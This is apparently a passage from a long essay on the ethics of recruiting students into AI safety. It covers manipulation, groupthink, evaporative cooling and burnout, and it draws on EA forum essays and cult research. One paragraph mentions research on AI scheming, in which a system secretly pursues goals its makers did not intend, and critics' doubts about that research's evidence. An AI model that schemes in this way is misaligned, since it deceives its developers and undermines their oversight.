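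Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason for firm rules that applies even to people with no bias. In *What Deontological Bars?*, he supposes that someone really can foresee that breaking a rule would turn out well. Far more people believe they have this ability than actually have it, and an exception for those who have it would excuse everyone who believes they do. A commenter on *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, goes further, arguing that rules coordinate people with different beliefs and values, so they have to apply even when a person thinks that following them is a mistake.

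Alexander also discusses a case very similar to recruiting, in which he could exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog to bring it more donations. He thinks this would be wrong, even though many bloggers mislead their readers a little. The best principle he can find is that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless refraining means cooperating while an enemy cheats. He doubts that losing 10 per cent of his subscribers to less honest bloggers would justify an exception, and he can't say what number would. A safety recruiter who loses a few students to an AI company with a misleading sales pitch is in much the same position.

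### How listeners respond to steering

Manipulation can fail even if nobody discovers a lie, because the listener may sense it. In *Perils of optimizing in social contexts* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long involved in EA, warns against privately working out, during a conversation, how to get the other person to say yes. He doesn't object to working out how to explain something clearly or put someone at ease. But he thinks that people, especially clever people, are often good at noticing when someone is steering them, and that they are right to trust that person less.

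In his example, two students each take 12 subjects. You learn by chance that Alice got a B+ in chemistry, and you hear Bob boasting that he got an A- in history. Bob's grade is higher, but you might reasonably guess that Alice is the better student, because Bob probably chose his best grade to boast about.

The discount is easy to estimate. On the American scale, an A- is worth 3.7 points and a B+ is worth 3.3. Suppose each student's grades follow a bell curve around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of 12 grades will then be about 0.65 points above the average. If Bob picked his best grade, his average is probably about 3.05, roughly a B, while the best guess for Alice is still 3.3.

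A student who hears three impressive arguments for working on AI safety does not know whether they are a fair sample of the evidence or whether the recruiter picked the best three out of thirty. If the student suspects the recruiter of picking selectively, even excellent arguments will lose much of their force.

Cotton-Barratt thinks listeners should do more than correct for the selection. Speakers know better than listeners which facts they have held back, so they will still gain something by manipulating a listener who only corrects for selection. He recommends a small extra penalty to remove that gain. The response should also be larger to make up for manipulation that goes unnoticed, which is the same point Christiano makes about hidden lies. He adds that this matters especially for building communities, where the people being steered are supposed to become friends and allies.

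Students discount even honest recruiters' arguments, because they know what the recruiters want. Recruiters can reduce this discount by also presenting the evidence against their case. An organiser who raises the strongest objection to the 10 per cent figure, and admits that junior research posts already attract too many applicants, makes the remaining arguments more believable.

Cotton-Barratt gives no measurements of how often people notice steering. A first-year student who is eager to make friends and new to the arguments may notice much less than Cotton-Barratt assumes. If so, the student will not discount what the recruiter says, and the manipulation will work.

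### Rules that make large efforts predictable

In *Ethical Design Patterns*, Anna Salamon (2025), who has worked on AI safety for many years, looks at what manipulation does to a whole movement. She compares ethics with programming. Programmers can't build a large program if every part may affect every other part in unexpected ways, so they rely on "design patterns", standard ways of organising code that keep it simple enough to understand. She thinks that rules such as "tell the truth" keep large social efforts simple enough to understand too, and that without them people can't predict whether an action will help or hurt.

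She writes that pressuring or manipulating a relative may well backfire, and so may a well-funded campaign to pressure the public. She thinks efforts to reduce the danger from AI have backfired fairly often. By contrast, buying tea or organising neighbours to clean up a park has predictable results because it seldom interferes with what anyone else is trying to do. People created that predictability deliberately, through rules such as the one against stealing. Similarly, a postal service can keep honest records and promote people for good work, so that what is good for a postal worker is also good for the service.

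When recruiting is honest, accurate information helps both the organiser and the student, because both want to know whether the student would be good at the work. Once the organiser is hiding something, the student's efforts to find out the truth become an obstacle for the organiser.

Many people in AI safety feel that "don't die" is more important than any other rule. Salamon herself thinks that companies probably shouldn't build something that most experts give more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. But that aim can conflict with other rules, including the rule against giving governments powers that might lead to totalitarianism. She allows that it might sometimes be best to override the other rule. Her list of the costs uses totalitarianism as its example:

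- Totalitarianism becomes more likely, and by more than necessary, because the movement finds it hard to care properly about that cost.
- People who hate totalitarianism oppose AI safety and muddy the arguments, so it becomes harder to agree about the risks and the movement's efforts backfire in ways it can't foresee.
- Campaigners who hate totalitarianism themselves put less energy into the work, and think less well because part of their mind isn't engaged.
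- They may lose related good habits, such as respecting people's freedom even when they could easily afford to.
- People who want power for bad reasons use AI safety as a cover story, and campaigners mistake them for allies.

Salamon suspects that overriding other important rules does similar harm, and the list is easy to adapt to honesty. People in a field that allowed lies for the sake of survival would probably lie more than they needed to. People who hate manipulation would turn against the field. Organisers with a conscience would recruit half-heartedly and might lose the habit of answering frankly, while recruiting would attract people who enjoy controlling others.

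She would prefer "bridging" rules, which let people respect two principles that sometimes conflict. For example, Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath, and many other rules, to save a life. A bridging rule for recruiters might let them argue as forcefully as they like with true and relevant reasons, provided they stop when the other person says no.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai doubted that its historical examples support the theory. The essay credits the campaign by Mothers Against Drunk Driving with spreading ideas such as the "designated driver", but Wei Dai argued that people agreed about drunk driving only after accident statistics had made the danger undeniable. Cigarettes, leaded petrol and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer also did enormous, visible damage before people agreed to act, though there must have been good arguments against them much earlier. Wei Dai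 blamed natural differences of opinion, the lack of undeniable evidence, and the difficulty democracies have in resisting concentrated interests, none of which a better ethical slogan would fix. Wei Dai thought that the sort of persuasion that helped to pass laws against genetically modified crops in many countries, without clear evidence of harm, might work, but assumed that everyone in the discussion would be very reluctant to use it.

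Salamon accepted that she shouldn't have expected consensus. But she thought people hesitate to speak out against building dangerous AI because doing so conflicts with other things they value, and that they didn't hesitate in this way over the ozone layer.

Wei Dai is right about the history. Salamon shows that good rules sometimes accompany good results, but not that they cause them, and the laws on crops suggest that dubious persuasion can succeed. But a campaign for a law needs support only until the vote, while the field needs recruits to cooperate willingly for years.

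### Becoming someone who wouldn't lie

People may doubt that someone will stay honest if that person values honesty only for its results. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) illustrates this with two surgeons in a city that is short of organs. Neither would kill a patient for their organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would rather have Andrew operate on them, because Bob might kill a patient if he came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that he would not be discovered, whereas Andrew would have to abandon his whole morality first.

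A student might feel the same about two organisers who have never lied, one because they hate lying and the other to protect the field's reputation. The essay concludes that consequentialists should often try to become more like Andrew, by acquiring a real constraint that they won't drop when the calculation changes. This would make them more trustworthy than if they followed Christiano's rule only for its results, but they would sometimes refuse to do what would have been best. For example, an organiser with such a constraint wouldn't lie to the scientist even to save 8 million lives.

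Readers asked why a consequentialist couldn't pretend to be like Andrew. One answer was that people discuss their moral views openly and are fairly good at reading one another, so the pretence would often fail. How anyone acquires the constraint is less clear. The essay suggests giving in to ordinary moral feelings, or at least not overriding them, but it also says that the change has to be close to irrevocable. One commenter compared this with Pascal's wager, since seeing the advantages of believing in God doesn't enable someone to believe at will. Proving to others that the change has happened is also hard. Another reader suggested that getting angry at being lied to, instead of calmly disapproving, may be weak evidence of a real aversion to lying. But consequentialists get angry too, and a skilled manipulator could fake the anger.

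Few people would need to develop this aversion from scratch. The essay notes that most self-described consequentialists probably have such constraints already, and wouldn't harm someone directly even if they had an argument for it. The practical advice for an organiser who already dislikes lying to students is to avoid using the high stakes to reason that feeling away.

### Lies that nobody discovers, and short deadlines

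Most of these arguments assume that someone will notice the manipulation and that the people involved will deal with one another again. Timeshare sellers can prosper by pressuring tourists because they need each tourist to buy only once. Christiano considers an extreme case in which nobody will ever learn what he did and nobody affected knows anything about him or people like him. He thinks real situations are hardly ever close to this, because every way of finding out would have to fail at the same time.

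An organiser who leaves out a good objection during a private conversation runs little risk of being found out, because a student who hears the objection a year later can't tell whether the organiser knew about it. The risk of discovery therefore deters false deadlines much more than omissions, which are easier and more tempting.

Hoffman describes how deceiving people can harm the deceiver even if nobody finds out. He has trained himself to pursue his aims by giving people reasons, so concealment doesn't come naturally to him when he plans what to say. He believes that if he thought of people as objects with levers, he would be better at manipulating them but worse at evaluating arguments. Similarly, an organiser who keeps hiding the best objection may gradually stop taking it seriously. But this harm comes from habitual deception, not from a single lie. A consequentialist should tell a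 helpful lie if they could be certain that it would stay secret forever and never lead to another, though Yudkowsky's argument gives them reason to doubt that they could be certain.

A short AI timeline also weakens the case for honesty. If AI is going to kill everyone or transform the world in two years, it matters little whether the field would lose trust in the third. This doesn't help an organiser who invents an application deadline, because the student can check the programme's website in a minute. But hiding how many people burn out might take years to cause trouble. Suppose that hiding it gains the organiser 0.05 recruits now but would lose 0.3 recruits after two years, as disappointed students warned others. It gains recruits overall only if the organiser is more than 83 per cent sure that the AI will arrive before those losses. The median leader in the February 2026 survey gave a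 25 per cent chance that AI would be able to do most jobs by 2030. Forecast timelines have shortened since then, but an organiser would still need to be remarkably confident about the date.

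## Whether pressure selects for agreement and weakens judgement

A recruiter who never lies can still do harm by pressing people hard. Critics of EA's student groups argue that pressure drives off people who argue back and keeps those who go along, so the membership slowly becomes more compliant. They also argue that it teaches those who stay to stop questioning what they hear. Either effect would damage the field's epistemic culture, meaning its habits of forming, questioning and correcting beliefs. The damage would be hard to notice because the number of recruits would look healthy.

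### Alice and Bob

Theo Hawking's essay *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* explains the selection effect with two imaginary students at the first session of an introductory EA course. Alice has met plenty of people with strange views, from communists to cryptocurrency enthusiasts. The organisers borrowed their arguments from professors, so she expects to hear some she can't answer on the spot, and being unable to answer doesn't convince her. She can see that the work would matter if the organisers were right. But she is unimpressed when she disputes some of their assumptions and they thank her, don't really reply, and build the rest of the session on those same assumptions.

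Bob came to university without much idea of what to do with his life and would secretly like someone to tell him. The arguments amaze him. Accepting them would give him a way to be good and useful, and friends who want the same things. He isn't sure how he would tell if the arguments were wrong, and he rather wants them to be right.

An organiser with one free hour and a target of ten committed members will probably spend the hour with Bob. Hawking accepts that this may be the right choice in any single case, but warns that when hundreds of organisers make it every year, "eventually EA as a whole becomes more Bob than Alice". New organisers are themselves recruits, and they copy the methods that recruited them. In a movement that doubles every year, half the members have been there for less than a year, so a method that spreads fast soon determines what most of the movement is like.

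Alice resembles a friend of Hawking's at another university. The organisers of his course invited criticism in the first session, thanked him for his and never returned to it. Another friend, now in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, liked the ideas but stayed out because she felt that nobody could be only partly involved. Groups seldom hear about such people, because those who leave after an introductory talk don't have to explain why, and those who have heard that the group is a cult never come to the talk.

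One reader called the two students "the merest speculation" and proposed instead Cindy, a sceptic who finds EA attractive, and Dennis, an aimless believer who joins some other society. The objection is fair, because Hawking's friends show that people like Alice exist, but not that they outnumber people like Cindy. A few people like Cindy commented under the essay, including a mid-career data scientist who thought EA's uniformity felt "a little like indoctrination" but had still signed up for the introductory course.

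### A hundred students

An example with invented numbers shows how much the approach could change who joins. Suppose that 100 students hear about a group, and 20 of them are Alices and 80 are Bobs. A mild approach recruits 25 per cent of the Alices and 10 per cent of the Bobs, or 5 Alices and 8 Bobs. An intense approach recruits 10 per cent of the Alices and 25 per cent of the Bobs, or 2 Alices and 20 Bobs.

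The intense organiser has 22 recruits to report and the mild one has 13. But Alices make up 38 per cent of the mild organiser's group and only 9 per cent of the other. If one Alice is worth $v$ Bobs, the two approaches are equally good when

$$5v + 8 = 2v + 20,$$

which gives $v = 4$. The intense approach gains 12 Bobs and loses 3 Alices, so it does better only if an Alice is worth fewer than four Bobs.

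The threshold depends heavily on the mix of students. With 50 Alices and 50 Bobs, the intense approach gains one Bob for each Alice it loses, so it does worse if an Alice is worth more than one Bob. With 5 Alices and 95 Bobs, it does worse only if an Alice is worth more than 19 Bobs. CEA has concentrated its efforts on a small number of selective universities. If independent-minded students are more common there, pressure does the most damage where organisers have the most resources to apply it.

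Whether an Alice is worth four Bobs depends partly on how unequal people's contributions are. If, as Jurkovic assumes, a tenth of the people in the field do nine-tenths of the good, then nearly all of a recruit's expected value comes from the chance of ending up in that top tenth. To be worth four Bobs, an Alice would have to be between four and five times as likely as a Bob to get there. Hawking claims that the best AI safety researchers all reason unusually well, but offers no evidence for this. If the claim is true, it would make such a ratio believable.

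There are reasons to value an Alice more highly than her own research alone would justify. Junior posts already have far more applicants than places, so the 12 extra Bobs may mostly compete with one another. Someone good at spotting mistakes also improves other people's work. If an Alice persuades a team of ten to drop a hopeless project eighteen months early, she saves fifteen person-years of work.

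But people who dispute premises don't necessarily judge them well. Some find fault with everything and never finish anything. Much useful research consists of carefully carrying out someone else's plan, which a Bob may do very well. The example also assumes that people come in two fixed types, but the best-known first-hand account of a retreat suggests that they don't.

### Banerjee's retreat and Banerjee's group

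*University EA Groups Need Fixing* describes the retreat that won Dave Banerjee over to AI safety, where there seemed to be little to do except nod and occasionally say "that makes sense". Banerjee knew that no single conversation should count for much, but gave in because almost everyone there held the same view.

A newcomer at a retreat can easily give too much weight to agreement. Suppose that each independent, well-informed person who holds a view should double the odds a listener gives it. Ten such people would multiply the odds by about a thousand. But if all ten took the view from the same few essays, they should count as closer to one person, and the odds should roughly double. The newcomer has no easy way to tell whether the people around them reached their views independently.

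Banerjee thinks retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system". The place is unfamiliar, and a newcomer who disagrees with the hosts stands out. Anyone who does the reading afterwards is already overconfident because of the retreat. Back at Columbia, Banerjee found that saying one cared about AI safety earned approval and needed no defence, while doubting it required an explanation. Banerjee concluded "I got duped" only after several months and a rereading of critics including Hawking.

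By then Banerjee was running the Columbia group and doing similar things to others. In the last week of one introductory course, Banerjee asked five participants which problem was the most pressing. Two chose global health, two chose AI safety and one chose climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI, and Banerjee suspected that their reasoning was weak. Banerjee urged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses without asking about their reasoning, and didn't follow up with the other three.

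Several readers thought this was poor evidence of groupthink, and they were right that two out of five is not many. Nobody expects a student who worries about the climate to have a degree in climate science, either. One reader suggested a better test: whether people can explain their view in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard. But the story does show an organiser sorting people by their conclusions. The two who gave the expected answer got help and the other three got none, regardless of how good their reasons were.

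Banerjee also organised a friendly retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania. It persuaded none of them to take EA seriously, and Banerjee felt like a failure despite knowing that persuasion wasn't supposed to be the goal. Critics of retreats seldom mention this episode, but it weakens their case. Another retreat had converted Banerjee for a few months and this one had no such effect, so retreats evidently don't always persuade the people who attend.

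Commenters on the same essay reported mixed experiences. A student who had helped restart a group elsewhere told an almost identical story and had left, convinced that CEA would have funded anyone willing to lie about prioritising AI safety. An organiser at the University of Waterloo had seen none of this. The group there pays nobody, runs no introductory course, and helps students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. Some commenters who had met senior people in the San Francisco area said those people had pressed them hard for their reasons even when both sides agreed.

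The most useful comment came from someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. Its workshops deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make participants more open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this risky, but admired the workshops for using it only to teach better ways of thinking. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risks needed reducing, yet the commenter never heard anyone there discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. The commenter was dismayed to hear that student groups were using this intensity to promote a conclusion. The comment is testimony from an insider with no grudge against the method that intensity makes people more receptive.

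### When disagreement looks like a waste of time

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, replied to Banerjee sympathetically. He had felt social pressure himself, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI, and his biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he would hold very different ones if he had been around different people. He thought it was very hard for one group both to work out what is true and to change the world. He wrote that someone who believes the end is near sees a person who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful", because they spread misinformation.

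This explains how an honest and kind organiser could end up ignoring Alice. If the world may end in a few years, an evening spent on her objections is time the organiser could have used to help Bob find a job. MacAskill added that local groups want to succeed, and that new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

But the organiser's reasoning is worse than it looks, even if we accept its premises. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI safety and that a tenth of them are doing work that is worthless for a reason nobody has noticed. Suppose also that an objection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the problem and moving those 200 people to work of average value. Hearing it out is then worth 0.02 of an average researcher. On the figures used earlier, pressing a student adds 5 percentage points to the chance of gaining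 someone who contributes a tenth of the average, which is worth 0.005, or a quarter as much. These numbers are invented, and most objections from first-year students are old ones. Still, a short deadline isn't a reason to put recruiting the student ahead of hearing the objection, because moving an existing researcher to better work produces results within months, while a student needs years of training.

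MacAskill also thought that newcomers had a false picture of what experienced people believed. Core researchers were often much less certain than "the vibe" suggested, and most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to EA, were rather sceptical that AI posed an existential risk. If so, students were conforming to a consensus that the people they were trying to imitate didn't share.

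### Fixed answers and evaporative cooling

EA's members often describe it as a question, how to do the most good, rather than an ideology. In 2026 hbesceli argued that recruiting had undermined this. The philosopher Peter Singer once compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose end is out of sight. Within EA, hbesceli wrote, organisers often have a pretty good idea where people will get off, because they designed the escalator to take them there. An organiser whose grant depends on which careers members choose may be sincere, but members would be wise to get a second opinion.

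hbesceli thinks that communities select for people who share their outlook even when nobody is trying to recruit. Someone may be committed to helping others impartially and still doubt the case for AI safety, or dislike putting numbers on everything. Such people seem less "aligned", so they feel less at home, look like weaker candidates for jobs and gradually drift away. Efforts to increase engagement then speed this up, since it is easier to engage people who already agree.

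hbesceli calls this process "evaporative cooling", a term taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The fastest molecules in a cup of tea are the most likely to escape as steam, so the remaining tea gets cooler even though no individual molecule had to slow down. Similarly, the members of a group with the strongest doubts are the most likely to leave, so the average opinion hardens even though nobody has changed their mind.

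A group's average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe can rise quickly when its sceptics leave. Suppose ten members put the chance at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Their average is about 17. If the three most sceptical members leave, the average rises to about 24. The remaining member at 5 per cent, who used to be unremarkable, is now the group's biggest sceptic, and the two at 10 per cent look sceptical too. If those three also leave, the average rises to 35. A newcomer would then meet four thoughtful people who all put the chance at 20 per cent or higher.

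If pressure makes sceptics more uncomfortable, they leave faster, and the members who remain agree more with each other. Pressure also hides the loss, because new recruits replace those who left. Surveys of members don't help much, because they don't count the people who have gone. For example, one reader answered hbesceli with a 2024 survey of EA in which overall satisfaction had stayed stable, though people who had joined longer ago were less satisfied.

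The strongest reply to hbesceli was that movements exist to act on answers. The head of CEA's work on growth wrote that a question nobody acts on helps nobody, and asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. Another reader compared organisers with science teachers, who explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, encourage pupils to question things, and do no harm if some pupils become climate scientists. When someone asked whether EA's answers deserved as much confidence as cell biology, this reader retreated to a comparison with economics or conservation biology. A third person pointed out that many economists vigorously dispute the arguments about AI.

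The comparison with teaching holds up to a point. A teacher may teach an answer, but how firmly should depend on how settled the answer is. Informed estimates of the chance of extinction from AI run from about one in a million to more than one in three, so an organiser who follows the example of a good science teacher would teach the subject as a live dispute and would not treat a student's doubt as a sign that they haven't read enough.

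### How this could misdirect research

Engineers find out that a bridge is bad when it cracks, but safety researchers seldom get a signal like that about the catastrophe they most want to prevent, because it either hasn't happened yet or will happen only once. A commenter on Hawking's essay said that the field lacks meaningful feedback on its most important questions, which tempts people to produce results that merely look impressive. Researchers therefore have to rely on colleagues to correct their mistakes.

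Suppose many of those colleagues learned in a student group that people get invitations for agreeing and only polite thanks for objecting. They will tend to pick topics that respected people already favour. Mentors in those topics then get plenty of applicants, funders take the crowd as a sign of promise, and a few years later the next mentors come from that crowd. The field could end up putting far too much effort into one idea, even if everyone involved is honest and hard-working.

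Transformer describes two possible examples. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to determine what the parts of a neural network are computing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. In 2024 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in the area, gave a wry explanation of its popularity: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

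The other example is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. A group of researchers compared it with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes, in which scientists read too much into the animals' gestures. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the papers reporting scheming. They criticised the field's standards of evidence and wanted better experiments because they took the danger seriously.

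Neither case shows that recruiting pressure caused the damage. Both could come from a small field whose members share funders, offices and friends, as Transformer suggests, and fashions also spread through fields that nobody was pressed to join. DeepMind's change of course also shows that somebody was still checking. The two cases do show that a community that agrees too readily can send a lot of talented people in one direction, which is the last step in the critics' argument.

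### Recruiting for the Unification Church

Almost all the evidence so far is testimony, most of it from selective universities and about EA as a whole. Measurements of intense recruiting have to come from elsewhere, and the best-known study is of a religion. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Unification Church, whose followers regarded its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as a Messiah. The British press and many parents believed that the church brainwashed young people.

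In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that the Church offered her access, and that arranging independent funding and a complete list of British members took about two years. She lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time, held interviews that often lasted eight hours or more, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of surveys, lists 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

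She also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. A 1984 review of her book in The Spectator says the hosts never left guests alone and kept complimenting them. Barker herself was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose.

According to The Spectator, 10 per cent of the guests joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts at around the same time had very similar results. Barker concluded that the Church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible.

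This is evidence against the view that a weekend of pressure can convert a roomful of students, which some people hope for and others fear. It is consistent with Banerjee's unsuccessful retreat, and with Banerjee's own change of mind a few months after the successful one. An organiser who counts converts at the end of a retreat will overestimate how many researchers the field has gained.

But the comparison has serious limits. Full-time members of the Church gave up their careers to sell flowers in the street and might marry someone they had never met. A student at an AI safety retreat need only change a career plan, so a larger share may well agree. Given how much the Church demanded, 4 per cent is also a lot of people to win over. Barker had no group of guests who received a milder invitation, so we can't tell from her figures how many recruits the pressure added or lost. Her figures also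 count only who joined and stayed, and don't measure whether those people reasoned worse afterwards.

Research on who joins gives Bob some support. Barker's (1986) survey of the field, *Religious Movements*, reported that psychological tests had found little sign that converts to new religions were unusually weak or pathetic, though some clinical psychologists strongly disputed this. CREST's *twist how beliefs may come and go*, from a British centre that studies security threats, notes that people who join demanding groups often say they were attracted by a message about making the world better and by the part they could play in it. Banerjee was ambitious and idealistic, as many good scientists are. These traits may make people both easier to recruit and more useful.

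Barker also gives a reason to treat former members' testimony with care. Those whom "deprogrammers" had forcibly removed from a movement condemned it much more harshly than those who had left on their own, and people's accounts of joining and leaving became more selective over time. Banerjee left freely, wrote soon afterwards and admitted that feeling betrayed had made the tone aggressive. That makes the account more trustworthy than the average exposé, but it is still one person's explanation of why they changed their mind, written after they had changed it again.

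Psychologists use the word "reactance" for people's urge to resist when they feel that someone is limiting their freedom to choose. This fits the earlier point that listeners discount what they hear when they sense that someone is steering them. But the critics' claim about selection also requires that people like Alice notice pressure sooner, or mind it more, than people like Bob do. If everyone minded it equally, pressure would shrink the group without changing its character.

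The evidence that pressure weakens judgement is somewhat more direct, at least when the pressure is frightening. Experiments in laboratories and with patients awaiting treatment at a dental clinic suggest that frightened people get worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A recruiter who dwells on the end of the world may have a similar effect for an evening. But unless the organiser invents a deadline, students usually have months to calm down before they commit to anything.

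A fairly simple trial on student groups could test both claims. Organisers could randomly assign applicants to a retreat or to the same number of hours of ordinary meetings, then ask everyone, including dropouts, to state the best argument against their own view. Hawking proposed a cheaper first step, offering pizza to people who had left an introductory course in exchange for hearing why they left.

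### What organisers say in reply

In an important caveat, Banerjee suspects that most people who become deeply involved already had a similar view of the world, and that the facilitator's persuasiveness plays a smaller part. If so, the claim that pressure changes how people think is weaker, since there was less to change. The claim that pressure selects for agreement still stands and may be stronger, because a group that mainly finds people who already agree is selecting for agreement, even if its organisers believe they are teaching.

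The head of CEA's university groups team shared some of Banerjee's worries but rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by lowering people's defences. She argued that few students set aside time to think about what to do with their lives, and that a retreat gives them that time and introduces them to people who have changed course. Her own first retreats were intense, and she often felt that she didn't belong. She didn't regret them, but she was glad to have had another community at home that would argue with her. She also said that CEA's most common reason for turning down a new group was that its organisers "agree with" the ideas without understanding them. This suggests that CEA filters out some unthinking agreement but also evidently encounters a good deal of it.

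Hawking concedes that full commitment matters more in AI safety than in most fields, where a hundred sympathetic civil servants might do more good than one convert. This is a good reason to look for people who will make AI safety their career, but not to prefer Bob. An Alice who accepts the premises after examining them can commit just as fully, and she may be less likely to leave at the first good objection. Hawking also argues that recruiting at the expense of good reasoning "risks trading the best for the worst", because contributions to AI safety are very unequal.

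Hawking had blamed a metric, the number of highly engaged members, for making organisers chase people like Bob. The organiser from the Global Challenges Project replied that most student groups are too small and chaotic to optimise for anything. Their leaders have a few hours a week between lectures, and they talk to people who already agree because that is quicker and less tiring than arguing with people who don't.

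If so, lazy recruiting selects for agreement at least as strongly as zealous recruiting does. A group that puts up one poster and waits will attract students who have already read about AI risk and liked what they read. Alice won't come, and nobody will look for her. A milder approach therefore doesn't necessarily produce a more critical group, and the example of the 100 students favoured the milder approach by assuming that it does. If the mild approach recruited only 10 per cent of the Alices, as the intense one does, it would end up with 2 Alices and 8 Bobs, and the intense approach would be clearly better.

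On Hawking's account, groups win Alices through work that student groups rarely do. Somebody has to take her objection away, look for the best answer, and come back to admit it if there isn't one. This sustained work aimed at a particular person counts as high-intensity recruiting in the broad sense, but it consists entirely of giving her reasons. If it won 30 per cent of the Alices and 10 per cent of the Bobs, the group would gain 6 Alices and 8 Bobs, and it would do better than the pressing approach if an Alice was worth more than three Bobs.

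## Urgency and burnout

Pressure can also harm recruits' health. An organiser who thinks that AI may kill everyone within a few years might expect a new recruit to work through weekends, drop hobbies and put off having children until the danger has passed. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon wrote that various people had told her they were putting parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency, and she tried to work out when that makes sense.

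### Borrowing from the future

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals or exercise, running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends. Salamon calls this borrowing from the future. Her first principle is that the length of the emergency determines how much borrowing is sensible. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to stay up all night, while someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping normally.

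Her second principle is that it matters how well people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose the house unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what would help, so working long hours at a mind-numbing job may be worth it. Someone who doesn't know what would help should mostly keep up their general abilities, through wide reading, new skills and friendships. These are more likely to be useful than whatever the person would gain by sacrificing them.

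Salamon thought people had a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. Most of those burning themselves out on one approach might, for all she knew, contribute at least as much by building general abilities, even over five years. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and she said her conclusion rested more on this poor understanding than on the timing.

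Whether overwork increases a researcher's total output depends on how far away the deadline is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher gives up rest and produces 30 per cent more than usual for nine months, then burns out and works at half speed for eighteen months before recovering. If the deadline is six months away, the researcher gains the equivalent of 1.8 months of ordinary work. If it is three years away, the researcher loses 6.3 months. The break-even point is a deadline about 14 months away.

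With fifteen years to go, a researcher who has one such breakdown still loses only 6.3 months of work, which is bearable. But one who goes straight back to overworking after each recovery loses more than three years, and one who leaves the field for good after the first breakdown loses about fourteen.

Nobody knows the deadline. If it is either six months or three years away, overworking is worthwhile only for a researcher who is at least 78 per cent sure that it is six months.

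Forecast timelines have shortened since 2022, but this changes Salamon's conclusion less than it otherwise would, because she had already allowed for a danger only a couple of years away. But her two principles are less independent than she suggests. General abilities take time to pay off, so with six months left there is little point in learning a new science, however poorly people understand the situation. Only what helps immediately, such as being well rested, is still worth protecting. More of her advice holds with three years left, and all of it holds with fifteen.

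Some people may also know better now what to work on. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by William MacAskill and a colleague, lists writing detailed plans for using existing techniques among the most valuable work if timelines are short. Someone writing such a plan has a clearer idea of what would help than most researchers had in 2022. But people in the field still disagree about whether whole research areas are worthwhile, and newcomers know the least. Salamon had seen people in effective altruism burn themselves out on "random ML [machine learning] internships", which she thought made no sense. She thought overwork was more plausibly worthwhile for people with an unusually good plan, though she still doubted it.

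Overwork can also do harm without causing burnout. Elias Schmied argues in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) that people who are unsure whether their work helps or hurts need to watch their own reasoning carefully, but that trying very hard leaves them less time to reflect and makes them more prone to motivated reasoning. This is a good reason not to exhaust people even when the deadline is close, because a researcher who is speeding up dangerous systems by mistake does more damage by working longer hours.

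### How recruiting could cause burnout

Some causes of burnout have nothing to do with how a person joined the field. One is the subject itself, since few jobs require people to think every day about the death of everyone they know. Another is ordinary working conditions. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), by someone who spent the summer at Constellation, a San Francisco-area office shared by many AI safety organisations, describes newcomers who were surprised by how often senior colleagues left expectations unclear or failed to follow through. Bene (2026) describes an AI safety "gig economy" of short fellowships and grants. Among 647 former fellows from nine programmes, 21.5 per cent had done another such fellowship at some point. People who have to reapply for work every few months may well burn out, even if nobody pressed them to join.

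Recruiting can add to this if it relies on guilt. On the earlier illustrative figures, a recruit's career saves 4,000 lives in expectation, or one for every 20 of its 80,000 working hours, so a week's holiday seems to mean two fewer lives saved. A student who changed careers because of such a calculation has no obvious reason not to apply it to time off. The calculation is wrong because it assumes that tired hours are as productive as rested ones, but following it feels conscientious.

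On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, distinguished between "clean" and "dirty" fuel, an idea he credits to Stephen Zerfas. Dirty fuel is motivation that comes from being harsh with oneself. Greenberg says people are afraid to give it up because it often works, but that it does a lot of psychological harm and may not last.

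A hurried recruit may also commit to the work before finding out whether they like it. In *My Model Of EA Burnout*, Logan Strohl describes a hypothetical person who values beauty, novelty and comfort as well as other people's wellbeing. The person learns that everyone might die, becomes more frightened than ever before, and over a couple of years changes career, friends and hobbies to suit the values they think they ought to have. They give up designing computer games, which satisfied several of their old values. Eventually they can't think about work without panicking and can't care even about excellent opportunities. Strohl, who has recovered from severe burnout, thinks recovery takes years, perhaps a decade, and admits that the model leaves out other causes.

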